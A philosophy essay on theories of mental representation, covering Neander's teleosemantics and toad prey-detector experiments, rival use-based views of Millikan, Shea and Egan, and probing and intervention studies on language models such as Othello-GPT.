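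This definition does not involve probabilities. Neander calls her theory informational, but she means only that one event carries information about another if the second caused the first. Ancestral systems must have responded to Cs, and doing so must have helped the organisms that had them, but C need not be the most probable cause given the state, or the cause that makes the state most probable. Killing some bees could change what a predator represents on the statistical theories, but not on Neander's, at least until selection had had time to act.

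A second clause covers analog representations, where "analog" means the opposite of "arbitrary", not of "digital". The heights of the mercury in a thermometer are analogs of temperatures because similarities and differences among the heights mirror those among the temperatures. The words "cool", "warm" and "hot" are arbitrary, since nothing about their shapes or sounds mirrors the order of the temperatures.

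Neander needs this clause because animals seem able to represent things that their ancestors never met. David Hume's example was a man who has seen every shade of blue but one and can still imagine the missing shade. For a simpler case, suppose an animal's visual system represents the length of objects by how fast a cell fires. The animal's ancestors met objects 1, 2, 4 and 5 centimetres long, and the cell fired 10, 20, 40 and 50 times a second in response. None of them met a 3-centimetre object, so selection cannot have favoured any response to that length, and the first clause gives a rate of 30 no content. But if the system has the function of producing analogs of lengths, with faster firing for longer objects, then 30 represents a length between 2 and 4 centimetres, because that function gives the firing rates their contents as a set.

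Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, set out how the clauses combine. In outline:

1. If the system has the function of producing analogs of external items in response to those items, the state represents the item of which it is an analog.
2. If not, but the system has the function of producing the state in response to something, the state represents that thing.

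If either step yields several contents along one causal chain, a further rule selects the most distal of them.

The analog clause may not give states contents as exact as Neander wants. An earlier review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2019), describes a system with five states that represent acceleration. Selection has fixed the content of the first as zero, the second as between 0 and 1 metre per second squared, and the fifth as more than 5. The third and fourth states never occurred during selection. Neander allows equal steps between states in an analog system to represent unequal steps in the world. The third state could then mean 1 to 2 and the fourth 2 to 5, or the third could mean 1 to 4 and the fourth 4 to 5, and nothing in the system's history determines which. Similarly, the firing rate of 30 must represent something between 2 and 4 centimetres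 but need not represent 3.

Hundertmark also argues, in *Explaining how to perceive the new*, that this mirroring of relations, called second-order similarity, cannot explain how animals perceive properties that no sensory system has ever encountered. He proposes identifying functions with manifestations of dispositions instead. The difficulty seems serious but limited, because it affects the theory's account of new contents but not of familiar ones.

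### The toad experiments

Neander tests her approach on the toad's T5.2 cells, for which unusually good data exist. Common toads eat beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which are mostly narrow and move in the direction of their long axis. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo Visual System* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) examined how well cells in the visual system distinguish such objects from others of the same size.

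They began with a black square, 2.5 millimetres on each side, moving against a white background. Then they made one side 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long and kept the other at 2.5 millimetres. The bar moved like a worm if its long side lay along the direction of movement. The researchers called the same bar an "antiworm" if its long side lay across that direction. In the behavioural tests, the shapes circled each of 20 toads at a distance of 7 centimetres, and the researchers counted how often per minute the toad turned towards them. In the recordings, the shapes crossed the region of view to which a given cell responds in a paralysed toad, and the researchers measured the cell's average firing rate.

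Toads preferred the wormlike bars. The longer a bar was across its direction of movement, the less often they turned towards it and the less the T5.2 cells fired. Squares of various sizes produced intermediate firing, and the toads' behaviour followed the same pattern. To compare the cells with the animals, the researchers correlated the curve for each class of cell with the curve for turning:

| Cell class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation with turning, wormlike bars | Correlation with turning, crosswise bars |
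|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation for wormlike bars is the same in all six classes, so it does not separate them. Only the correlation for crosswise bars distinguishes the T5.2 cells, and R2 cells in the retina have a similar value. These are also correlations between averages, taken from different animals and only five bar lengths, so a gap of 0.1 is weak evidence by itself.

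A further measure compares a cell's response W to a wormlike bar with its response A to the same bar moving crosswise:

D = (W − A) / (W + A)

A cell that fired 20 times a second for the first and 5 times for the second would score 0.6, and one that fired only for the first would score 1. The T5.2 cells responded selectively, but Ewert and colleagues found no cells anywhere that responded to only one configuration.

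Later recordings from freely moving toads make the link with behaviour much firmer. Ewert describes how a T5.2 cell's firing rose sharply when a wormlike bar came into view, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. When the same bar moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. If the toad was inattentive, even the wormlike bar produced only weak firing, and the toad did not try to catch it. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey that was not there.

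The selectivity comes from two opposing inputs. T5.1 cells excite the T5.2 cells, and TH3 cells, which respond to large objects and crosswise bars, inhibit them. When Ewert's group destroyed the pretectal region that supplies the inhibition, the T5.2 cells and the toads no longer responded differently to the two kinds of bar. Toads have the preference as soon as they develop from tadpoles, which eat plants, and before they have caught any prey. This is good evidence that natural selection shaped the preference, although training toads to feed from a human hand can weaken it.

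### Worm, food or small moving thing

*Worm* is the least plausible candidate for what the firing of a T5.2 cell represents, because millipedes and strips of card also activate the cells, and a worm dragged sideways would hardly activate them. *Food* or *prey* is more plausible, because toads snap in order to eat, and the cells exist only because the things that activated them were often edible. Neander's own candidate is a configuration of visible features, roughly *small elongated thing moving lengthwise*.

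She uses two principles to decide. Perceptual representations must be of things to which the system is normally causally sensitive, and the brain must be able to extract visual content from what the retinas supply. *Food* fails both, because nothing in the toad's visual system responds to nutritional value as such. Collier mentions a red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, that toads find distasteful but that still activates the cells, and toads snap at it. Edible things that do not look and move in the right way have little effect.

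Ewert's description of T5.2 cells is close to Neander's, although he prefers to call them prey detectors. His reason is that their firing measures the probability that an object fits the toad's category of prey. But he defines that category by shape and movement, and finds its limits by seeing what toads will turn towards.

The cells also represent where the object is, since each one responds to a particular part of the visual field. Dretske adopted the backward reading in 1988, and Neander objects that it makes the location too vague. This reading never favours a small area over a larger one that contains it, just as it favours disjunctions, so the most probable location would be much less precise than the toad's aim.

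Mendelovici and Bourget reply that the two principles are not neutral, because the first is already close to a causal theory of content and nobody who rejects such theories will accept it. They allow that the principles may suit the notion of representation that vision scientists use, but doubt that we apply the same notion to someone who remembers a beach. The criticism seems right, since the principles cannot convince someone who thinks that use determines content. But they do give those who already favour causal theories a reason to hold that the state represents the visible shape rather than food.

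Martinez raises a more awkward difficulty for Neander, because it concerns her own causal clause. What we count as a cause varies with context. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a frog's visual system responds to bugs by responding to their visible features, and the classic 1959 study of the frog's eye described a system for detecting "an accessible bug". The contents can be no more definite than the causal claims they depend on. Neander can answer by asking what happens when shape and food occur separately. Inedible things of the right shape activate the cells and food of the wrong shape does not, which favours shape over food as the cause, whatever the context. But the test depends on which changes we allow, so some vagueness remains.

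Her answer also has the drawback that a toad makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a moving strip of card, because a small elongated thing really is moving lengthwise in front of it. Errors are still possible, since frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and their states then misrepresent what is there.

### Does the science need functions?

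Neander also gives a general argument from scientific practice, which she calls methodological. Physiologists explain how bodies and brains work by appeal to "normal-proper" functions, the kind that allow for malfunction. Cognitive scientists use the same notion of function to explain the brain's cognitive functions. They also treat cognition as the processing of information, of the kind that smoke carries about fire. So these scientists already recognise states that are about things, because the states carry information, and that can go wrong, because the states have functions. Neander concludes that cognitive science supports her kind of theory.

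Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, accepts Neander's description of what T5.2 cells respond to, but denies that normal-proper functions play any part in the science. Computational theories explain an ability by identifying a mathematical function that the system computes. For example, David Marr's theory of vision explains edge detection, without reference to evolution, as a calculation that finds where brightness changes sharply across the retina.

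Such theories have their own standard of error. If an adding system is given 57 and 43 and enters the state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake, because the sum is 100. If it enters a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned. The mathematics and the assignment of numbers to states are enough to draw these distinctions, whatever the system's history.

Egan makes a similar point about the toad. To explain how it recognises prey, researchers had to find the right cells and establish exactly what activates them. They could say what the cells' function was only after that, when they had already explained the recognition. She concludes that Neander has "the order of explanation backwards". She also thinks that calling the firing a representation is just a convenient way to describe what the cells respond to.

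Part of the reply is that the order in which researchers discover facts can differ from the order in which those facts depend on each other. People could recognise water long before they knew its chemical composition, but the composition is what makes it water. Selection could likewise determine what a cell represents even if we must study the cell's responses to find out. This reply protects Neander's theory of content, but it does less to defend her methodological argument, which requires that scientists themselves use the notion of function.

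A better defence of that argument starts from damage. Martinez stresses Neander's point that there can be no dysfunction without normal functioning, and the toad experiments illustrate it. After the lesion, a T5.2 cell fires strongly at crosswise bars. Researchers treat the intact toad as the standard and say that the cell has lost its selectivity, and they use the loss to work out what the missing input normally does. If only the cell's causal sensitivities at the time mattered, they should say instead that it now detects a wider range of objects.

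Egan can accept a standard without accepting that selection sets it. The intact toad might be the standard just because most toads are intact, and she says that Neander's argument needs more than some notion of normal functioning. But Egan's alternative also needs something to make addition the right description of a machine that answers 99 to 57 + 43. The machine has failed at addition, but it has perfectly computed another function that agrees with addition everywhere except for that pair. Egan would presumably appeal to what best explains the system's successes, and Neander can appeal to what selection favoured. So the science does seem to need a standard that the system's present behaviour cannot supply, but Neander has not shown that it must come from natural selection.

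### Caused by a thing, or varying with it

Collier agrees with Neander that content depends on selected functions, but denies that the function must be to respond to a cause. He holds that a state represents C if the system has the function of producing the state so that it covaries with C, which means that each makes the other more probable. For example, the position of a barometer's needle covaries with a coming storm, even though the storm does not cause the needle to move, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

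This differs from the view that a state represents its most reliable cause, because selection need not favour the toad whose cells are the best possible evidence of prey. More accurate cells may use more energy than they save, so firing only has to coincide with prey often enough for the benefit of the meals to outweigh the wasted snaps.

On Collier's theory, the firing of a T5.2 cell has two contents, because it has the function of covarying with wormlike things and, by doing so, of covarying with prey. Neander would count this as a failure to settle the content, but Collier considers it an advantage. Neander's theory supplies only the content *wormlike thing*, which explains how the visual system processes its input. Collier's also supplies *prey*, which explains why the toad snaps, since snapping makes sense only if prey is there.

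She may not need the second. She can say that toads snap at wormlike things because such things were often food for their ancestors. This explains why the behaviour is useful without including food in what the toad represents. Collier's theory may also assign too many contents. Our ancestors may have evolved the ability to see red because it helped them find ripe fruit, but seeing something as red is not seeing it as ripe fruit. Collier replies that his reasons for giving the toad's state two contents do not apply to human perception. However, his definition covers sensory systems in general.

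The perception of distance is a harder case for Neander. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection from the philosopher Todd Ganson that some visual cues are statistically related to an object's distance but not caused by it. A system could evolve to use such a cue, and its states would then have the function of covarying with distance but not of responding to it. If such states exist, Neander's causal clause implies that they don't represent distance, and it is much harder to deny that vision represents distance than to deny that the toad's vision represents food.

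## Rival views: content fixed by use, or by the scientist's purposes

Neander's theory implies that a toad's vision makes no mistake when the toad snaps at a strip of card. Other philosophers disagree, because the snap was supposed to get the toad food. They think that what a state represents depends on how the animal uses it.

### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan set out the best-known theory of this kind, biosemantics, in 1984. It grounds content in the role representations play in the lives of organisms, as Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) explain in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*. Like Neander, Millikan relies on natural selection. But she divides the system into a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which responds to it, and she holds that the consumer determines the content.

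In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates the division with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, which helps if a leopard is near; look up at another, which helps against an eagle; and look down at a third, which helps against a snake. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the listeners' behaviour determines what the call represents.

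In the toad, the producer is the part of the visual system that makes the T5.2 cells fire. The consumers are the systems that turn the toad, shoot out its tongue and make it swallow, and their job is to feed it. Millikan determines the content by looking at normal conditions, those under which a system did what it was selected for. When snapping fed the toad's ancestors, there was food where they snapped. The firing therefore represents food at that place, and it is an error when a strip of card causes it.

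A condition can be normal in this sense without being usual. A sperm's function is to fertilise an ovum, so the presence of an ovum is a normal condition for it, although very few sperm reach one. Similarly, the toad's state could represent food even if most of the small moving things around it were inedible.

### Why production may not be enough

A theory that fixes content by a state's causes has to specify the conditions under which those causes count. Millikan denies that appealing to statistically normal conditions is enough. Lecture notes titled *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the example of a red face, which might be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, all of which are quite normal causes.

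Neander escapes this objection because she appeals to selected functions, not to frequencies. But a defender of Millikan can reply that a cell that fired at every worm but affected nothing else would not help the toad, so selection could never have favoured it for responding to worms. Selection acts on how a state is produced only through the state's effects, so it seems arbitrary to ignore those effects when we work out the state's content.

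Neander can accept the premise and still hold that selection favoured a response to shape and movement, not to nutrition. *How Frogs See the World* supports her side with an empirical test of whether a theory assigns the contents that our best scientific explanations of an animal's behaviour require. According to the paper, Millikan's theory fails this test for frogs because it wrongly includes being frog food in the content and leaves out being small, dark and moving.

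Millikan's theory also has a selection problem, even though it fixes content by use rather than by cause. A snap feeds a toad only if the prey is nutritious, free of poison and small enough to swallow. All of these conditions held when snapping succeeded in the past, so something has to determine which of them belong to the content.

The reply seems convincing as an account of how a toad picks out its targets. But defenders of use are usually more interested in why the behaviour succeeds, and Nicholas Shea bases his theory on that question.

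### Shea: the relation that explains success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) holds that a state's content must depend somehow on how inputs produce it, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. He points out that psychologists can agree about what a system responds to and how it behaves, yet still disagree about what it represents. For example, they dispute whether infants represent what other people believe or only track what those people do.

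Shea's proposal, varitel semantics, starts from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. A state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information helps explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation between the two must not be a coincidence. He also allows a second kind of relation, in which the structure of a set of representations corresponds to the structure of what they represent, as in the map of places in a rat's hippocampus.

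This gives production a larger part than it has in Millikan's theory, because the state must carry information about what it represents. But information alone leaves many candidates for what the state represents. If the toad's task is to get food, the correlation between its cells and food at a certain place presumably explains its success better than their correlation with a pattern on the retina, even if the cells correlate more closely with the pattern. What the cells represent then depends on how we describe the task. This is easier to settle for a machine than for a toad, since engineers can state what they trained a machine to do.

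### Testing for use in a language model

Artificial networks also make it much easier to test what a system does with its states, because researchers can change any activation and run the network again. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas shared by several theories of content into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

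1. the activations carry information about the property;
2. the model uses that information to perform its task;
3. the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test the first criterion, researchers train a probe, a second and usually much smaller network that tries to predict the property from the model's activations. They then check its predictions on inputs that it has not met before. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and let I(Z; h) be the amount by which the activations reduce it. A probe's average loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, gives a lower limit:

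I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

For example, if a sentence's subject is singular half the time and plural half the time, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a probe has an average loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the subject's number.

According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers usually take a successful probe to show that the model has learned information relevant to the property, but the probe's success does not show that the model uses that information. Early activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe can extract almost any property from them by doing the necessary computation itself. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with vision in *Use and usability*. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process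 them much further before it can act on that information.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes altering the activations so that they carry less of that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether performance suffers in the way one would expect if the model had been using it. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing the information about number changes this to 50 percent each, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were", its performance may be worse, but its output still reflects that the subject is singular.

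It is difficult to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations may carry information about many properties. An edit meant to remove information about number might also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, and the resulting errors would look like evidence that the model was using number. Harding recommends training probes for other relevant properties and checking that their predictions hardly change after the edit. If nobody can alter information about one property without altering information about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

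The third criterion requires an intervention in the opposite direction. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. This distinguishes a mistaken representation from a missing one, because a model with no information about parts of speech would have no such representation to correct.

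*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts criteria close to Harding's first two but drops the third, the possibility of error, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Dropping it may be reasonable if the aim is to detect representations, but it is the most informative criterion for deciding what a state represents, since the contents *dog* and *dog or fox* differ only in whether the state is wrong when it responds to a fox.

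Harding designed the criteria to suit followers of both Neander and Millikan, and does not offer them as a complete theory of content. They do not settle whether content depends on what produced the activations or on what later layers do with them, but studying inputs alone cannot show that the second criterion is met.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods is to a small model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the position and colour of the discs to know which moves are legal.

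Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it 20 million games of random legal moves, but no rules and no picture of the board. Each move was represented only by a label for the square where the disc was placed. After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because when the researchers left out of the training data every game that opened with one particular move of the four possible, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

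They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations in fixed proportions, got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one additional layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2 percent for an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why even this result is inconclusive. The activations might preserve only the list of moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could recover that list, learn the rules of Othello during training and compute the board from them. The poor result on the untrained network counts against this explanation, since some information about the moves survives there too, but does not rule it out.

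Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored some of the original information. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

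| Altered board | Cases | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal play could produce it | 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Legal play could not produce it | 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edits made the model predict moves for a board different from the one in the actual game. This worked even for impossible boards. No legal list of moves leads to such a board, so it is hard to see how the edited activations could be just a record of the moves. The later layers seem to use the state of each square to determine which moves are legal.

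This is good evidence that Harding's first two criteria are met. But Li and colleagues edited the activations by following the gradient of the probe's error, and Harding notes that such edits could also change information about other properties. The experiment also partly meets the third criterion. After an edit, the activations misrepresent a square in the real game, and the model's predictions are wrong in the way one would expect. A more direct test would start with a game in which the model chooses an illegal move on its own and check whether correcting its activations leads it to choose a legal one.

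This work dates from 2022. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes had failed because they had been trained to detect the wrong property. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Black plays on odd-numbered turns, so a black disc counts as "mine" on those turns and as "yours" on the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as settling the worry about the probe, because a linear probe is too simple to work out the board itself, and because edits along the linear directions change the predicted moves as the earlier edits did.

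*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurements on the original model. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, nonlinear probes were right 89.2 percent of the time and linear probes 74.5 percent. When squares were labelled mine, theirs or empty, both were right nearly 99 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the investigation to seven families of models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as working in two broad steps, first updating its record of the board and then using that record to predict legal moves.

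The change from *black* to *mine* illustrates what use can add to a theory of content. A probe can recover either property from the activations fairly well, so information alone does not determine which one they represent. But whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are in the line, and their colour matters only because it shows whose they are. The content *mine* explains how the later layers succeed, and it is also easier for them to extract.

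A model's use of a representation is not enough to support claims about its general understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has acquired a representation of the board that contributes to its predictions. But a system can reason well with a map without being able to make another one, so calling the representation a "world model" does not show that the system has any wider ability to learn about the world.

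### Egan: content as a gloss

Frances Egan, who denies that the science of the toad needs Neander's functions, has a more general argument that would apply to Millikan's and Shea's theories too. Heemskerk (2025) sets it out in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* before arguing against it. Egan separates the "theory proper" of a cognitive ability from the "gloss" that scientists put on it. The theory proper specifies the mathematical function the system computes, how the system computes it, and the features of the environment with which the system's states regularly vary. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

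Content belongs to the gloss, which helps readers see how the mathematics bears on the ability they want to understand. A scientist might write that certain cells represent faces, even though their activity varies just as regularly with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line. She chooses *face* because she is explaining how we recognise faces. On Egan's view, no further fact about the cells makes *face* the correct choice.

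Egan says content would have to meet two conditions to be part of the theory proper. Scientists would have to use it to distinguish types of state, so that a change of content would mean a change in the system itself. And some natural relation, not the scientist's interests, would have to determine it. She argues that content meets neither condition. The same circuit could compute the same function in a different environment, where we would assign it a different content. The long dispute over toads and frogs also suggests that no single natural relation picks out one content.

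On this view, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a helpful description of a network unit, judged by how well it serves a purpose. Whether the unit is in error when another monument activates it would also depend on that purpose. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of the vehicles, arguing that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts and that the best division depends on what researchers want to do, such as control the model's output or detect deception.

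### One state with several contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, reach a conclusion like Egan's from the way neuroscientists now study groups of neurons. Suppose that two neurons respond to a mixture of two quantities in the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Neither neuron's firing rate is enough to determine X or Y, but the sum of the two rates is X and their difference is Y. If the neurons fire at 4 and 2, for example, then X is 6 and Y is 2. The pair therefore carries information about both quantities.

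Their main example is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Two macaques watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue told them to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of movement, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Across the population, however, activity along one direction varied with the movement, and activity along a roughly perpendicular direction varied with the colour. Both signals were present on the same trials, whichever feature the monkey had to report.

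Having two contents is different from having one disjunctive content. If green dots are moving left, a state with the content *red or moving left* is correct, but a state that represents the dots both as red and as moving left is right about the movement and wrong about the colour.

Hacohen and Vishne argue that no natural fact can give one state two contents. They say that to represent X is to represent only X, just as being legally married to one person generally excludes being married to another. Someone could be married to different people under the laws of two countries, but only relative to each country. Similarly, a state could represent movement relative to one function and colour relative to another. But both functions are present together in nature, and nothing in nature singles out either one. As they put it, "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". Only a researcher can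 localize, by attending to one function at a time, so the contents depend partly on the researcher's interests.

The last step is doubtful. A person married under one country's law is married there whether or not anyone is thinking about that country. Similarly, if a state has one content relative to one function and another relative to a second, both relations can hold without anyone choosing between them. A researcher's interests determine which content she talks about, but it does not follow that they create it.

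One can also deny that the two contents share a vehicle. Activity along the movement direction can change while activity along the colour direction stays the same, so each direction could count as a vehicle with its own content. Hacohen and Vishne insist that the vehicle is the whole population, because every neuron contributes to both directions. Researchers who study language models, by contrast, usually treat each direction as a separate feature. A direction could still have more than one content, since the toad's state may represent both shape and food even if we treat it as a single vehicle.

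### A defence of content

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that content can meet them. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. Each cell they recorded has 50 weights, and its response is the sum of the face's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance.

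Both types of cell perform the same mathematical operation, a dot product. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao could distinguish the cells only by mentioning what they encode. Egan could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why the weights have their values, because the weights describe how the cell responds to things outside the animal.

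But Egan already allows the theory proper to include regular connections with the environment, so Heemskerk needs to show that content is something more specific. He adds that the system must be able to detect the property and that later parts of the brain must be able to decode it. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter recording from the cell could tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain could not. The cell would therefore not represent the difference between green and blue for the animal.

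These restrictions combine a producer constraint with a consumer constraint, and neither depends on what a scientist finds convenient to say. However, in Heemskerk's own example, the evidence that the consumer constraint is met is incomplete. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the responses of about 200 cells and suggested that the brain decodes the responses in a similar way. Heemskerk agrees that this needs further testing.

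He also concedes a good deal to Egan about ordinary labels. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a precise technical meaning but did not define "face", so he counts the claim that these cells represent faces as a gloss. By that standard, a feature's label would count as part of an explanation only if it had a similarly precise definition and there was evidence that later layers can use the property it names. Even then, the restrictions would only narrow down the property. In the face example, they don't settle whether the cells represent the shape of the face or the shape of its image on the retina, because a brain that can detect and decode the first can usually do the same for the second.

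## Whether a state represents the object or something between

Asking what later parts of the brain can use often leaves the distality problem unsolved. Selected functions look more promising. Patterns on the retina never fed a toad, and one might expect natural selection to have given the T5.2 cells the function of responding to worms and nothing else. ("Worm" is short here for whatever visible configuration the cells respond to.)

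But a toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. An ancestor whose cells ignored the pattern would have missed the worm, so selection favoured the mechanism for responding to both. Neander accepts this. Balthazar reports in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that, on her view, when selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. The same reasoning applies to the light on its way to the eye and the signals in the optic nerve, so on her basic definition the firing of a T5.2 cell represents every link in the causal chain. This definition does not rank causes by probability, so the proof that nearer causes have higher forward probabilities does not apply to it, but the firing still represents the retinal pattern as well as the worm.

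The distality problem is whether the firing is about the object in front of the toad at all. It differs from the dispute over *worm*, *food* and *small elongated thing*, which Garson calls the vertical problem in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. Both sides in that dispute agree that the firing is about the object, but they disagree about which property it attributes to the object.

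Theories that fix content by use, such as Millikan's, can explain why a frog's state represents the worm rather than something between the worm and the state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither retinal images nor reflected light can feed the frog. A theory that fixes content by what produces the state needs a different explanation.

### Neander's rule and the insect that turns red

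Neander bases her rule favouring the most distal content on her causal notion of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa, so if a system has the function of responding to both, its state represents the worm.

The encyclopedia states the rule in terms of means and ends. Selection favoured responding to the pattern because this was a means to responding to the worm, and not the other way round. On either version, the rule compares only things the system has the function of responding to. This presumably rules out the worm's egg as the content, since toads gained nothing by responding to eggs that no longer existed.

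Some critics, including Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga, doubt that the rule is consistent with Neander's basic idea. If a state gets its content from having the function of responding to something, it is odd that some of these functions give it none. Schulte defends the rule's consistency but argues that it can assign the wrong content.

He imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. In ordinary prey, nutritional value does not produce the shape and movement to which the toad responds. Here, however, the potassium does produce the colour, so it belongs to the causal chain:

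potassium in the insect → red surface → reflected light → pattern on the retina → state

Selection favoured responding to red as a way of responding to potassium, and the red surface carries information about the potassium. The rule therefore implies that the toad's visual state represents the insect as rich in potassium. Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible surface properties, so she must either change the rule or accept that a toad's visual state can represent a hidden chemical property. Schulte suspects that some real cases, perhaps in the sense of smell, raise the same problem.

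Neander might reply that the toad responds to the insect in virtue of its colour, not its potassium. She tests such claims by asking what would happen if an insect had one property without the other. A red insect without potassium would still set off the state, and a potassium-rich insect that stayed brown would not. But a similar test would exclude the worm, because the retinal pattern without a worm would set off the cells and a worm without the pattern would not. She could limit the test to properties of a single event, which would exclude the potassium but not the worm. This seems to be her best reply, although it treats the insect's chemistry and colour as two aspects of one event when the chemistry causes the colour.

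### Many routes to one state

In 1986 Dretske proposed a different solution, based on how many ways a system has of detecting a thing. His magnetic bacteria have only one way of detecting oxygen-free sediment, and he conceded that this leaves their content unsettled. Suppose instead that an animal can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Either the snake's image on the retina or the vibration of its rattle in the ear is enough to produce a certain state. On Dretske's proposal, the state represents the snake, which both routes have in common. It cannot represent the image or the sound in particular, because either one produces it equally well.

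The routes need not involve different senses. Dretske allowed that a single sense might use several signs of the same thing. The system only has to turn a variety of stimuli into one state, which then guides behaviour.

This rules out each link on its own, but not a disjunction of the links. *Snake-shaped image or rattling sound* is true whenever the state occurs by either route, so the distality problem remains, now as a disjunction problem. Unlike *dog or fox*, which joins two different kinds of object, this disjunction joins stages on different paths from the same object, and it covers every path that leads to the state.

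Dretske's answer appeals to learning. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can already see and hear rattlesnakes and then learns to recognise their smell. The smell becomes a third trigger for the same state, and the rat may later learn a fourth. No fixed list of stimuli covers everything that produces the state over the rat's life, though the snake remains the same. Dretske concludes that if the state has a single content that stays the same as the rat learns, that content must be the snake.

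A critic can deny that the content stays the same over time. On any given day the rat responds to a particular list of stimuli, and perhaps the state represents that day's list. A good plastic snake would then cause no error, since it does produce a snake-shaped image. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and to meaning that does not vary over time fails to make misrepresentation possible.

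Garson replies that content should follow function. The mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of producing the state in response to whatever stimuli the animal's learning recruits, and no shared mechanism has the function of producing it in response to a particular list of stimuli. He thinks Dretske was wrong to speak as if the state also had a second content that changed over time.

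This deals with the lists, but "whatever stimuli the animal's learning recruits" also describes something between the snake and the state. The state may represent only *a stimulus of a kind I have learned to respond to*. That content would be true whenever a learned trigger produced the state, even if the rat was mistaken about snakes. If perception is to allow for ordinary errors, we have good reason to reject this content, but that reason comes from what we expect of perception, not from the number of routes.

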